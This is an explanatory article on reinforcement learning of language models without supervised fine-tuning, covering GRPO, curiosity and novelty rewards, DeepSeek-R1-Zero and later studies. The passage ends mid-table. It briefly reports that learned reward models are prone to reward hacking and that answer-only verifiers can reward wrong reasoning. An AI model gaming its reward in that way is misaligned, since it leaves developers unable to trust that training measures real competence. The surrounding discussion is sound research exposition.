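# Novelty and Curiosity Rewards in Reinforcement Learning of Language Models Without Supervised Fine-Tuning

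## The basics of reinforcement learning, exploration and intrinsic reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring what it does. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. AI developers use RL to train large language models on mathematics, programming and other tasks where software can check the answer. Before RL, most pipelines train the model to reproduce example answers. Some researchers skip this stage because they expect the model to explore unfamiliar solutions more freely without it. Some also add a second reward, for novelty or curiosity, to encourage further exploration.

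The idea of rewarding a learner for novelty dates from around 1990, and researchers developed it mostly in small simulated worlds and video games. They have since applied its vocabulary to language models, where parts of it fit badly.

### One problem, from pretraining to reward

How many whole numbers from 1 to 99 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both? There are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5, and six numbers (the multiples of 15) are in both lists. Removing those six from each list leaves 27 + 13 = 40. It is easy to subtract the six only once by mistake, which gives 46.

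A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on text but not trained further. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, its numerical parameters, so that it gives high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, writes this objective as maximising the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. Given the divisibility problem, a base model continues the text. The continuation may be a solution, or it may be another exam question, since exam papers list one question after another.

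Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same next-token objective but trains the model on prompts paired with example answers, written by people or other models. After SFT on worked solutions, the model answers the question, and tends to answer it the way the examples do.

RL replaces the example answer with a score. The model being trained is the policy, a probability distribution over outputs. Yang and colleagues define the state as the prompt plus the tokens so far, an action as the choice of the next token, and the next state as the old text with that token appended. The choice of token is the only random step. A rollout is one complete output sampled during training. A verifier, here a few lines of code, compares the rollout's final number with 40 and returns 1 or 0. For a programming task, the verifier runs the model's code against tests. Training on such scores is called reinforcement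 learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

This kind of verifier checks only the last line, so a rollout with two errors that cancel out still earns a reward of 1. Yang and colleagues list being right for the wrong reasons as one drawback of such a sparse reward. They also see an advantage, because a reward that does not prescribe a method leaves room for unexpected ones.

### Two meanings of "from scratch"

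RL without SFT applies this procedure directly to a base model. Papers also call it "zero RL", a name that recalls AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind presented in 2017. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and learned by playing against itself, with the rules of Go but no human games. It went on to beat the earlier AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Because that earlier program had begun by imitating human games, the result is a natural precedent for the view that imitation holds a learner back.

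Go is an imperfect precedent for skipping SFT. Move 37 of the second game against Lee, the most famous surprising move in computer Go, came from AlphaGo after it had gone through supervised training. A base model also does not start from random weights, since it has already learned to predict an enormous quantity of human writing, including worked mathematics. Skipping SFT therefore removes one round of imitation but keeps the largest one, which is pretraining.

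Without pretraining, a language model would get no usable reward. Two Go players making random moves still finish their game with a winner, so self-play provides a reward from the start. A language model with random weights emits random tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size Yang and colleagues give for the Llama 3 models, the chance of drawing three particular tokens in a row is about one in two quadrillion, so the verifier would in practice always return 0. In the literature on language models, "from scratch" therefore nearly always means from a pretrained base model.

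### How GRPO turns scores into updates

The RL algorithm behind much of this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against others sampled for the same prompt. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used it to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the best-known model to come from RL without SFT. For a group of rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

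Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If two of eight rollouts on the divisibility problem give the correct answer, 40, the rewards are two ones and six zeros. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of the two correct rollouts and lowers that of the other six. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from changing a rollout's probability, and a small penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

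A correct rollout gets a larger advantage when fewer rollouts are correct. If one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, but if seven are correct, each of them gets only +0.38. The advantage applies to the whole rollout. If a rollout first reaches 46, then finds the mistake and corrects the answer to 40, training reinforces the mistaken opening as much as the correction.

When all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) Such a group contributes nothing to learning the task, though the drift penalty still applies to it. A secondary reward can make the rewards within the group differ. DeepSeek-AI added one for putting the reasoning inside designated tags, which can distinguish one wrong rollout from another, but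 only by layout.

Exploration matters in practice when the policy rarely solves a problem. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, all eight rollouts fail about 92% of the time. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 rollouts per question, and all 16 would still fail about 85% of the time. The problems where a new approach would help most are therefore the least likely to produce any signal.

### Paying for novelty: counts and prediction errors

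In RL, exploration means trying actions other than those that currently look best. Language models get some exploration from sampling. The sampler divides the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. Engineers can also add a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the next-token choice. Neither method depends on what the policy has produced before.

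The training program computes an intrinsic reward from the learner's own state or history, not from success at the task. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) writes the total reward at step t as rₜ = eₜ + iₜ, where eₜ is the task reward and iₜ is the exploration bonus.

The simplest bonus is based on visit counts. When the agent (the system acting in an environment) has visited a state n times, the bonus for that state is 1/√n, so it shrinks with each visit. The bonus has this form because statistical uncertainty about a state shrinks at the same rate. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) explain in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that the method fails in large worlds because almost every state is new, so almost every count is zero. The same problem arises with text, since two correct solutions to the divisibility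 problem will rarely match word for word.

Their remedy is the pseudo-count. A density model, which estimates how probable each screen of a game is, gives a screen the probability ρ before seeing it and ρ′ just after. A large rise means the screen was unfamiliar. The pseudo-count is

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

A rise from 0.02 to 0.03 gives a pseudo-count of about 2, and a rise from 0.02 to 0.0201 gives about 196. Bellemare and colleagues tested this kind of bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms and very few points to find. Most published agents scored close to zero. With the bonus, their agent learned within 50 million frames to pass through 15 of the rooms.

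Another approach rewards an agent for surprise. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed around 1990 that an agent should have a model of its world and receive the model's prediction error as a reward. Errors are large where the agent has little experience, so the reward encourages it to explore. Predicting every pixel of the next image is hard and mostly unnecessary, so Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, predicted learned features instead. One network learns to infer which action led from one state to the next, which favours features the agent can affect. A second network predicts the next state's features from the current ones and the action, and its error is the reward.

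In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments with prediction error as their only reward. The agents scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games when they used learned features, and in 70% when they used features from a fixed random network. On some games they did worse than random play. The researchers suggest that the agents did well because designers lay out game levels so that finding something new also earns points, which is a reason to be cautious about the good results.

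### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for prediction error has an incentive to stay in front of a television showing white noise, because no model can predict the next frame and the error never falls. A better model would not remove this incentive, because even with perfect knowledge of the probabilities, the expected reward at each step equals the entropy of the next frame.

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues implemented the thought experiment. Their agent had to reach a goal by crossing a nine-room maze. It never got there when trained on the goal reward alone, but with a curiosity reward it typically learned to reach the goal every time. When they added a television and an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, although some runs eventually succeeded. The agent's control over the channel matters because, as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding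 Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out, features built to ignore what the agent cannot affect do not protect against noise that the agent triggers itself.

When a language model writes an answer, the text changes only by the tokens the model adds, so the randomness comes from the model's own sampling. Yang and colleagues warn that a reward for improbable tokens can increase when the output becomes incoherent.

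Random network distillation (RND) addresses the problem by changing what is predicted. A target network with fixed random weights converts each observation into a list of numbers, and a predictor network is trained to reproduce it. The squared difference between their outputs is the bonus. The target is deterministic, so the predictor can in principle learn the right output for any observation it has seen often enough. Burda and colleagues identify four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the thing predicted, a model unable to represent it, and imperfect training. Only error from too little data indicates novelty, and RND removes the error caused by randomness and by an inadequate model. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge.

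It is less certain how much of this was due to the bonus. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) compared several bonuses using the same learning algorithm and found that the older pseudo-counts matched the newer bonuses on that game. The comparison left out other techniques that had helped RND's score, so it tests the bonus alone, not the whole system.

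Another approach is to reward the agent for what it learns. Learning progress is the fall in error on an event A after a new observation, eₙ(A) − eₙ₊₁(A). *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) defines the reward as the number of bits saved when a learner finds a shorter description of its history. A dark room soon becomes fully predictable and white noise stays incompressible, so neither offers further progress to reward. Information gain is a similar, probabilistic measure of how far an observation moves the learner's beliefs, given by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs after and before it. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for their class of density models, information gain never exceeds 1/N̂. This bound links information gain to counting, and it also means that a bonus equal to information gain can shrink faster than one of 1/√N̂, which may be too fast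 for thorough exploration.

However, learning progress is hard to estimate. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compares rewards on a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells always show the same pattern of 200 binary pixels, and half show new random pixels at each visit. It measures the world model's remaining error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs.

| Reward for exploring | Final error (lower is better) |
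|---|---|
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |
| Error minus a learned estimate of the noise level | 1.86 |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| RND on the observed pixels | 6.84 |
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |

The agent rewarded for raw prediction error spent nearly all its time among the noisy cells. RND did as badly when its input was the noise itself, because each random pattern is a new observation. The agent rewarded for one-step learning progress avoided this problem but still did worse than random movement, which Bhaskara and Wang attribute to a single before-and-after comparison being unreliable. Their own method estimates how unpredictable each cell will remain and subtracts that from the current error. Random movement is an unusually strong baseline here because the grid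 has no walls, and they have not tested the method in anything larger.

A novelty reward is given for outputs unlike earlier or alternative ones, and a curiosity reward for surprise, uncertainty or learning, but authors often use the two terms interchangeably. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), a position paper co-written by Schmidhuber, proposes reserving "curiosity" for systems that improve a predictive model of their environment by interacting with it. Drawing more varied samples from a fixed model does not meet that definition.

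### Exploration within a response and across responses

The word "exploration" is also ambiguous in work on language models. Exploration within a response means trying, checking and backtracking in a single output. In one rollout on the divisibility problem, for example, the model may first answer 46, find that it counted 15 by mistake, and correct the answer to 40. Exploration across responses means variety among separate outputs. In one rollout, the model may subtract the overlap, as above. In another, it may find that every block of 15 numbers contains six that qualify (3, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 12 in the first), count 36 up to 90, and then add four more (93, 95, 96 and 99).

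A model can explore a lot within each rollout but little across rollouts, or the reverse. Eight long rollouts might each try the same two methods in the same order, with similar wording, while eight short ones might each commit to a different method from the first line. Response length and the frequency of words such as "wait" are evidence about exploration within a rollout. Evidence about exploration across rollouts has to come from several samples taken together, as with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct.

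In GRPO, the task reward can strengthen checking and backtracking without an additional reward, because they raise the chance that a rollout ends in the right answer. The advantage formula does not reward a rollout for differing from the others in its group, even though it needs differences in outcome to produce a learning signal. Eight identical rollouts would all earn the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from them.

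DeepSeek-AI skipped supervised fine-tuning because they hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns may limit exploration. They report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero then produced longer responses, with verification and alternative approaches inside each one. This supports the hypothesis for exploration within a single response, but does not show whether 16 rollouts for the same question use different approaches.

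Two solutions can also share almost no wording and still use the same method, such as subtracting the overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that most exploration methods for language models act on tokens or local decisions, so many outputs that look different may follow the same line of reasoning. Anyone designing a reward for variety across responses must first decide when two solutions count as the same.

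## Choosing the starting model, with or without supervised examples

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two arguments against supervised examples. First, a model that learns to reproduce human reasoning can become about as good as its examples, but it will not find better routes that people would never take. Second, people who write up a solution usually give the path that worked and leave out the checks and false starts, so a model that imitates write-ups learns little about checking. For example, a worked answer to the divisibility problem goes straight to 27 + 13 = 40, without first reaching 46 and finding the mistake.

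Examples that include the checks should fix the problem if it arises because human examples leave them out, but no human example will fix it if the cause is the ceiling.

### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

DeepSeek-AI started training from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. It prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each inside its own tags, without advising it how to reason. The reward was the equally weighted sum of a correctness score and a format score. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had observed that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training.

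Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference copy in the drift penalty with the current policy. The penalty therefore limited how fast the model changed, but not how far it could move from the base model over the whole run.

Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among 16 samples raised it to 86.7%. Responses grew steadily longer, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in reflective passages. In one response published by DeepSeek-AI, the model squares an equation twice, arrives at a fourth-degree polynomial, breaks off with "wait" and starts again from the original equation. Some of the growth in length came from a change at step 8,200,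 when DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

The model also mixed English and Chinese within a single response. The correctness reward does not discourage this, and DeepSeek-AI traces the mixing to pretraining text that was mostly in those two languages. For the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This lowered performance, but DeepSeek-AI accepted the drop to make the reasoning readable. The drop fits the idea that human conventions restrict a model, but it was small, and it does not show that the mixed-language reasoning contained any method a person would not use.

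DeepSeek-R1 also offers a rough comparison with a pipeline that includes SFT. DeepSeek-AI trained it from the same base model in four stages: SFT on a few thousand examples, RL, SFT on about 800,000 examples, and more RL. The first set of examples came largely from R1-Zero's correct outputs, which human annotators and another language model rewrote in a conversational style. The scores below are percentages.

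| Benchmark | R1-Zero, no SFT | R1 after first SFT | R1 after first RL | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

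R1-Zero scored higher than the final R1 on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions, but much lower on programming and instruction following. But SFT is only one difference between the two models. R1's first RL stage also used the language reward and kept the shorter length limit throughout, so we can't tell from the table whether SFT hurt R1's performance.

### Reflection before any reinforcement learning

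R1-Zero's base model had probably seen examples of reflection in pretraining, so RL probably did not produce the behavior from nothing. DeepSeek-AI used web pages and e-books and deliberately added no synthetic text, but it found that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The data also held a large amount of mathematics and code, and with it much written-out reasoning. According to DeepSeek-AI, this exposure lets the base model produce plausible candidate solutions, from which RL can pick out the good ones. Although R1-Zero skipped supervised training on worked examples, it may have learned to imitate other language models to some extent during pretraining.

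A better test is to look for reflection in base models before RL starts. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran RL without SFT on ten base models from several developers, using GRPO with eight rollouts per question and about 8,000 mathematics problems per run. They had GPT-4o label responses for four behaviours: backtracking, verification, setting subgoals and enumerating cases. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters showed these behaviours strongly before RL. Training made their responses longer and more accurate but hardly changed how often the behaviours appeared. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the behaviours come from the large amount of synthetic data in Qwen2.5's pretraining.

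In the base model Mistral-Small-24B, by contrast, verification and backtracking appeared in almost none of the responses before RL and in about half of them afterwards. In Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, enumeration and verification became three to four times as common, from a low initial rate.

These results bear on a dispute about where reflection comes from. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies as evidence that RL amplifies backtracking and verification only in base models that already have them. The Qwen results fit that view. The Mistral result looks like an exception, but it may be a smaller one than it appears, because "almost none" still leaves some reflection for RL to amplify. One pass through 8,000 problems with eight rollouts each yields 64,000 responses, so a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand responses would appear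 about 64 times. If it tends to lead to correct answers, RL can make it common. A reward can reinforce a behaviour only after it appears in a rollout, so the practical question is how rare the behaviour can be at the start.

The answer also depends on how researchers measure reflection. Zeng and colleagues found that keywords are only weakly related to reflection and verification, so R1-Zero's use of "wait" is weaker evidence than it seems. Long responses don't necessarily indicate reflection either. Responses from Mistral-7B-v0.1, an older and smaller model, often reached the length limit, but inspection showed they were incoherent text in a mixture of languages.

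### Where imitation held a model back

Zeng and colleagues also tested the effect of SFT directly. They ran the same RL on the Mistral-Small-24B base model and on versions of it that had first received 100 or 500 steps of SFT. The SFT data consisted of about 15,000 short worked solutions to school and competition problems.

The fine-tuned models began with much higher accuracy, but the base model overtook them during RL. The more SFT a model had, the lower its final accuracy and the shorter its final responses. Enumeration, verification and backtracking peaked at lower levels after 100 steps of SFT than with no SFT, and after 500 steps, enumeration and verification declined late in RL training. Repeating the experiment with general, non-mathematical SFT data led to much the same conclusion. RL without SFT raised the base model's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 27.6% to 49.6%.

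Of the experiments discussed here, this one most directly supports DeepSeek-AI's hypothesis, because it starts from a true base model and varies only the SFT. But it supports the argument about omission more than the one about a ceiling, because the examples were short solutions of the kind that leave out checks, and the model that imitated them went on to check less. The result also comes from only one model.

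SFT also normally teaches a model to follow instructions, including instructions about layout. Zeng and colleagues did without this step by rewarding only correctness in their main runs. A weak base model often solves a problem but lays out the answer wrongly, so a strict format rule penalizes correct attempts. When Zeng and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any response that did not put its answer in a designated box, training of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B dropped later in the run. DeepSeek-AI did use a format reward, but with a far larger base model.

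### Where imitation gave the training something to reward

RL cannot improve a model on a problem if every rollout fails, but a few supervised examples can help. In *G1*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 50 kinds of problem about graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. The easiest tasks include counting nodes, while the hardest tier includes finding a path that visits every node once and matching the nodes of two graphs that have the same structure. A program can check every answer.

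Guo and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They call these "base models" and the versions without extra SFT "Zero", but both models had already been through instruction tuning. The experiment therefore compares RL after general SFT with RL after general SFT plus a short round of SFT on graph problems, and does not test RL without SFT.

For the short course, Guo and colleagues had a larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, write solutions with reasoning. They kept only the correct ones, about 4,500, or roughly 90 per task. Then they ran 300 steps of GRPO with five rollouts per question. The figures below are for the 7-billion-parameter model.

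| Stage | Accuracy on the hardest tier |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.3% |
| SFT on graph problems only | 11.0% |
| RL only | 13.7% |
| SFT on graph problems, then RL | 23.6% |

A simple calculation suggests why the SFT helped. At a success rate of 3.3%, all five rollouts fail about 85% of the time, and at 11% they all fail about 56% of the time. These figures are rough because success rates differ between tasks and some tasks give partial credit. But RL added about 10 points without the extra SFT and about 13 points with it, so most of the final gap existed before RL, and a smaller part came from RL working better.

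The order was reversed on the easiest tier, where the model scored 96.9% with RL alone and 95.1% with SFT first. The smaller model gained more from SFT, which raised its average over all tiers from 50.1% to 59.8%. SFT also lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 69.8% to 65.8%. RL on graph problems then raised it to 71.8%.

The choice of training problems can matter as much as SFT. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 7.6% on the hardest tier after SFT and RL on all tasks, but 17.4% when Guo and colleagues restricted RL to the two hardest tiers. They suggest that easy tasks otherwise dominate training because correct rollouts are easier to obtain on them. The restricted run also used 16 rollouts per question instead of five and allowed longer responses, so the change of tasks may not explain the whole gain.

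### Counting distinct solutions

Matsutani and colleagues tried to count how many different solutions a model can produce, which accuracy and checking behaviour do not show. They compared four kinds of published model at three sizes: a base model and versions trained with RL only, SFT only, and SFT followed by RL. The SFT models had learned from long reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1, with the checks and changes of direction left in.

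For each competition problem, Matsutani and colleagues sampled 256 responses from each model. They measured the similarity of every pair of responses by how many short runs of characters the two shared, then grouped similar responses into clusters. They used the number of clusters as a proxy for the number of distinct solutions, counting correct and incorrect answers separately.

| Training step | Distinct incorrect solutions | Distinct correct solutions |
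|---|---|---|
| RL, from a base model or after SFT | Fewer | Fewer |
| SFT on reasoning traces | Largely preserved | More |

On this measure, SFT widened the range of correct solutions and RL narrowed it, the opposite of what DeepSeek-AI's hypothesis would suggest. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that the usual order of training works because SFT first adds correct solutions and RL then removes incorrect ones.

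They found a similar contrast in individual reasoning steps. They split the responses into sentences, grouped similar sentences into 2,000 clusters, and ranked the clusters by how often responses visited them. The frequency falls roughly as e^(−βr), where r is the rank, so a larger β means reasoning concentrates on fewer kinds of step. RL multiplied β by about 2.5, and SFT cut it to about a third.

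The models came from different developers, who used different data and amounts of training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of SFT or RL, whereas Zeng and colleagues' experiment did. The count also separates solutions by wording rather than method, so a model that has learned to vary its writing would appear to have more solutions. Even so, the drop in distinct correct solutions after RL gives reason to doubt that RL without SFT will produce variety. The next section covers a separate dispute over whether RL also makes models unable to solve some problems they could solve before, or able to solve new ones.

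### What could reconcile the results

The studies used "SFT" for quite different treatments, applied to different models.

| Study | Starting model | SFT data | Effect of SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Mistral-Small-24B, a base model | Short worked solutions | Lower accuracy and less checking after RL |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 3B and 7B | Correct reasoning from a larger model of the same family | Higher accuracy after RL on hard tasks, little effect on easy ones at 7B |
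| Matsutani and colleagues | Qwen2.5 base models, 1.5B to 14B | Long traces from reasoning models | More distinct correct solutions before RL |

Differences in the SFT data explain much of the conflict. A short solution shows a model how to reach the answer directly, while a long trace also shows it how to recover from mistakes. If SFT does harm because its examples leave out checking, then short solutions should suppress checking and long traces should not. Zeng and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their own result and suggest that future work try long reasoning traces or SFT methods that preserve diversity.

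The effect of problem difficulty depends on the model. Mistral-Small-24B already solved 43.6% of one standard set of competition problems before training, so RL had plenty of correct rollouts to reinforce and SFT had little to add. By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved about one in thirty of the hardest graph problems. The same pattern appears without SFT. When Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-v0.1 on harder problems, its accuracy got worse until training collapsed, while Qwen2.5-7B did best on the hardest set.

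Model size probably matters mostly because a larger model can solve more of the problems. This would explain why Guo and colleagues saw a bigger benefit from SFT at 3 billion parameters than at 7 billion, and why DeepSeek-AI could skip it at 671 billion. The amount of SFT may matter as well. Guo and colleagues used two passes over fewer than 5,000 examples, while Zeng and colleagues found that 500 steps did more harm than 100.

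These explanations are plausible, but the comparison does not test them because the data, model and task all differ between studies. A proper test would fine-tune copies of one base model on either short solutions or long traces to the same problems, then run the same RL on each copy with both easy and hard tasks.

### Reference solutions as a marking scheme

A collection of worked solutions can also help without serving as text to copy. Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *ExpRL*, use the solutions to mark the model's own attempts. The policy sees only the problem. A second language model, the judge, sees the attempt and the reference solution, and gives a score from 1 to 5 for how far the attempt follows the reference's techniques and strategy. The training program rescales this to between 0 and 1:

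s = (score − 1) / 4

An attempt that finds the right approach and then fails might score 4, for a reward of 0.75, whereas a check of the final answer would give it 0. Rewards can therefore differ even when all ten rollouts fail, so the model can still learn from them. Xiang and colleagues call this stage "priming" because ordinary RL with a check of the final answer follows it.

In one version, the judge scores the whole response. In the other, it scores the response so far at the end of each section, and each section after the first gets the change in score, sₜ − sₜ₋₁. If the score rises from 0.25 to 0.75 and then falls to 0.5, the second section gets +0.5 and the third gets −0.25. The first section gets its own score minus the final one, here 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. This keeps it on the same scale as the others, but it also gives the opening a negative advantage whenever the final score is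 higher than the first.

The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which had already undergone extensive post-training, and a copy served as judge. For the priming stage, Xiang and colleagues chose problems that the starting model had failed in all 64 attempts. They compared their method with SFT on the reference solutions, with GRPO on final answers, and with self-distillation, in which the model learns to match the predictions it makes when shown the reference solution. The table gives percentages on AIME 2026.

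| Priming method | pass@1 after priming | pass@16 after priming | pass@1 after further RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.5 | 80.3 | not applicable |
| SFT on reference solutions | 5.7 | 34.2 | 30.3 |
| GRPO on final answers | 51.4 | 77.6 | 58.8 |
| Self-distillation | 53.9 | 78.3 | 58.4 |
| ExpRL, whole response | 57.5 | 81.0 | 61.7 |
| ExpRL, section by section | 57.5 | 81.1 | 63.4 |

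SFT severely reduced the model's performance, and 500 further steps of RL did not restore it. The references were mostly human-written solutions, very unlike the model's own reasoning, and Xiang and colleagues argue that training a model to copy text it would rarely produce can disrupt abilities it already has. The result is a strong argument against this kind of SFT on an already capable reasoning model, but it does not show how the same examples would affect a base model.

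ExpRL gave the best results on all four mathematics benchmarks after further RL. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to broader coverage, meaning that the model gives some probability to a productive approach on more problems, but their results suggest that coverage grew only modestly. On AIME 2026, priming raised pass@1 by six points but pass@16 by less than one, so the model mainly became more reliable on problems it could already solve within 16 attempts. On HMMT, another competition, pass@16 rose by up to three points. The model also verified its work, corrected itself and backtracked more often.

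The judge's accuracy depends heavily on having the right reference. On mathematics problems, the average of its two error rates (accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones) was 17.8% with the correct reference, 39.2% with none and 50.4%, no better than chance, with the reference for another problem. In a second experiment, with an 8-billion-parameter model and a mixture of subjects, ExpRL again scored higher than GRPO on mathematics (31.0% against 24.9%) but lower on programming (41.9% against 55.0%). Running a program against tests already gives a good reward, and correct programs can look very different from the reference.

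This last point also applies to unfamiliar solutions outside programming. ExpRL rewards the model for following the strategy of a human solution, without requiring it to copy the wording. A response with a sound method that the reference does not use could therefore receive a low score in the priming stage. Later RL on final answers would fully reward such a method if the policy still produces it.

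### What speaks for each starting point

A base model is the better choice when it already solves a fair share of the training problems and the available examples are short, polished solutions. The evidence is strongest for exploration within a response. R1-Zero developed longer reasoning, and Zeng and colleagues found higher rates of checking and backtracking when they left SFT out. A base model is also the only starting point that can show what RL does by itself, though the answer depends on which base model is used. Qwen2.5 is a poor choice for showing that RL gives rise to reflection, because its responses already contain reflection before RL.

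SFT is worth using when the model almost never succeeds, or when its output must be readable and follow instructions. Guo and colleagues' results on hard graph problems show higher accuracy, but not more exploration in either sense. On one task, finding the shortest path between two nodes, accuracy rose but the 3-billion-parameter model used a narrower range of methods. It had used three approaches before training. After RL alone, it mostly searched outward step by step or found a path by inspection, and with SFT before RL, it relied mainly on the step-by-step search.

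For exploration across responses, the evidence favours SFT on long reasoning traces, since Matsutani and colleagues found more distinct correct solutions after it and fewer after RL. However, they distinguished solutions by wording and compared models with different training histories, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. Priming with reference solutions suits hard problems for which good solutions exist. It increased checking within responses, and its small gains in pass@16 may reflect slightly more variety across responses, but the evidence so far comes from models that had already been post-trained.

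DeepSeek-AI's hypothesis therefore has some support for exploration within a response, but very little for exploration across responses. Finding solutions that people would not think of is hoped to come from both. To test exploration across responses, researchers would have to run the same RL on one base model with and without prior SFT, then count the different methods it uses rather than the different wordings.

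## Measuring whether training widens or narrows a model's range

Because accuracy on a single attempt doesn't show the range of a model's abilities, researchers use pass@k to measure how many problems it can solve if it may try repeatedly, and various counts of diversity to measure how many ways it has of solving each one.

### Estimating pass@k from samples

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p, so evaluators draw N samples, count the c correct ones and compute

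pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the fraction is the share of all sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (OpenAI, 2021) gives this formula, which is unbiased when N is at least k, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true pass@k. Substituting c/N for p in the first expression gives values that are too low on average.

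Suppose two models each attempt two problems 64 times.

| Model | Correct on problem 1 | Correct on problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Y | 20 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.97 |

On problem 2, 60 of Y's samples are wrong, so the share of 32-sample sets without a correct answer is C(60, 32)/C(64, 32) = 0.057, and pass@32 is 0.943. (The biased shortcut gives 0.87.) On problem 1, Y's pass@32 is practically 1, so its average over the two problems is 0.97. X's average stays at 0.50 however large k gets, because none of its samples solved problem 2.

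X is the better model for someone who wants one answer. Y is the better starting point for more RL, since about 40% of its eight-rollout groups on problem 2 would contain a success, while X might never produce one. Pass@k does not measure variety of method, however. Y's 20 correct solutions to problem 1 could all be the same solution. (A later section covers a version for agents, pass@(k,T), in which T limits the interaction with an environment.)

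### Why rewarding correctness alone narrows a policy

RL on correct answers tends to move a model from Y's profile towards X's. Suppose a policy chooses among three methods for a problem: a common correct method, a rare correct one and a wrong one. Each has a score zᵢ, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The reward rᵢ is 1 for either correct method and 0 for the wrong one, so the average reward J is the total probability of the correct methods. Policy-gradient algorithms, the family that includes GRPO, change the scores in the direction that raises J. On average, a step of size η changes score i by

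Δzᵢ = η pᵢ (rᵢ − J)

The factor pᵢ appears because the policy learns about a method only when it samples it. The probabilities must still sum to 1, so a method becomes more likely only if its score rises by more than the average:

Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ (Δzᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ Δzⱼ)

The table applies these two formulas early and late in training, with changes given as multiples of η.

| Stage | Method | Probability | Change in score | Change in probability |
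|---|---|---|---|---|
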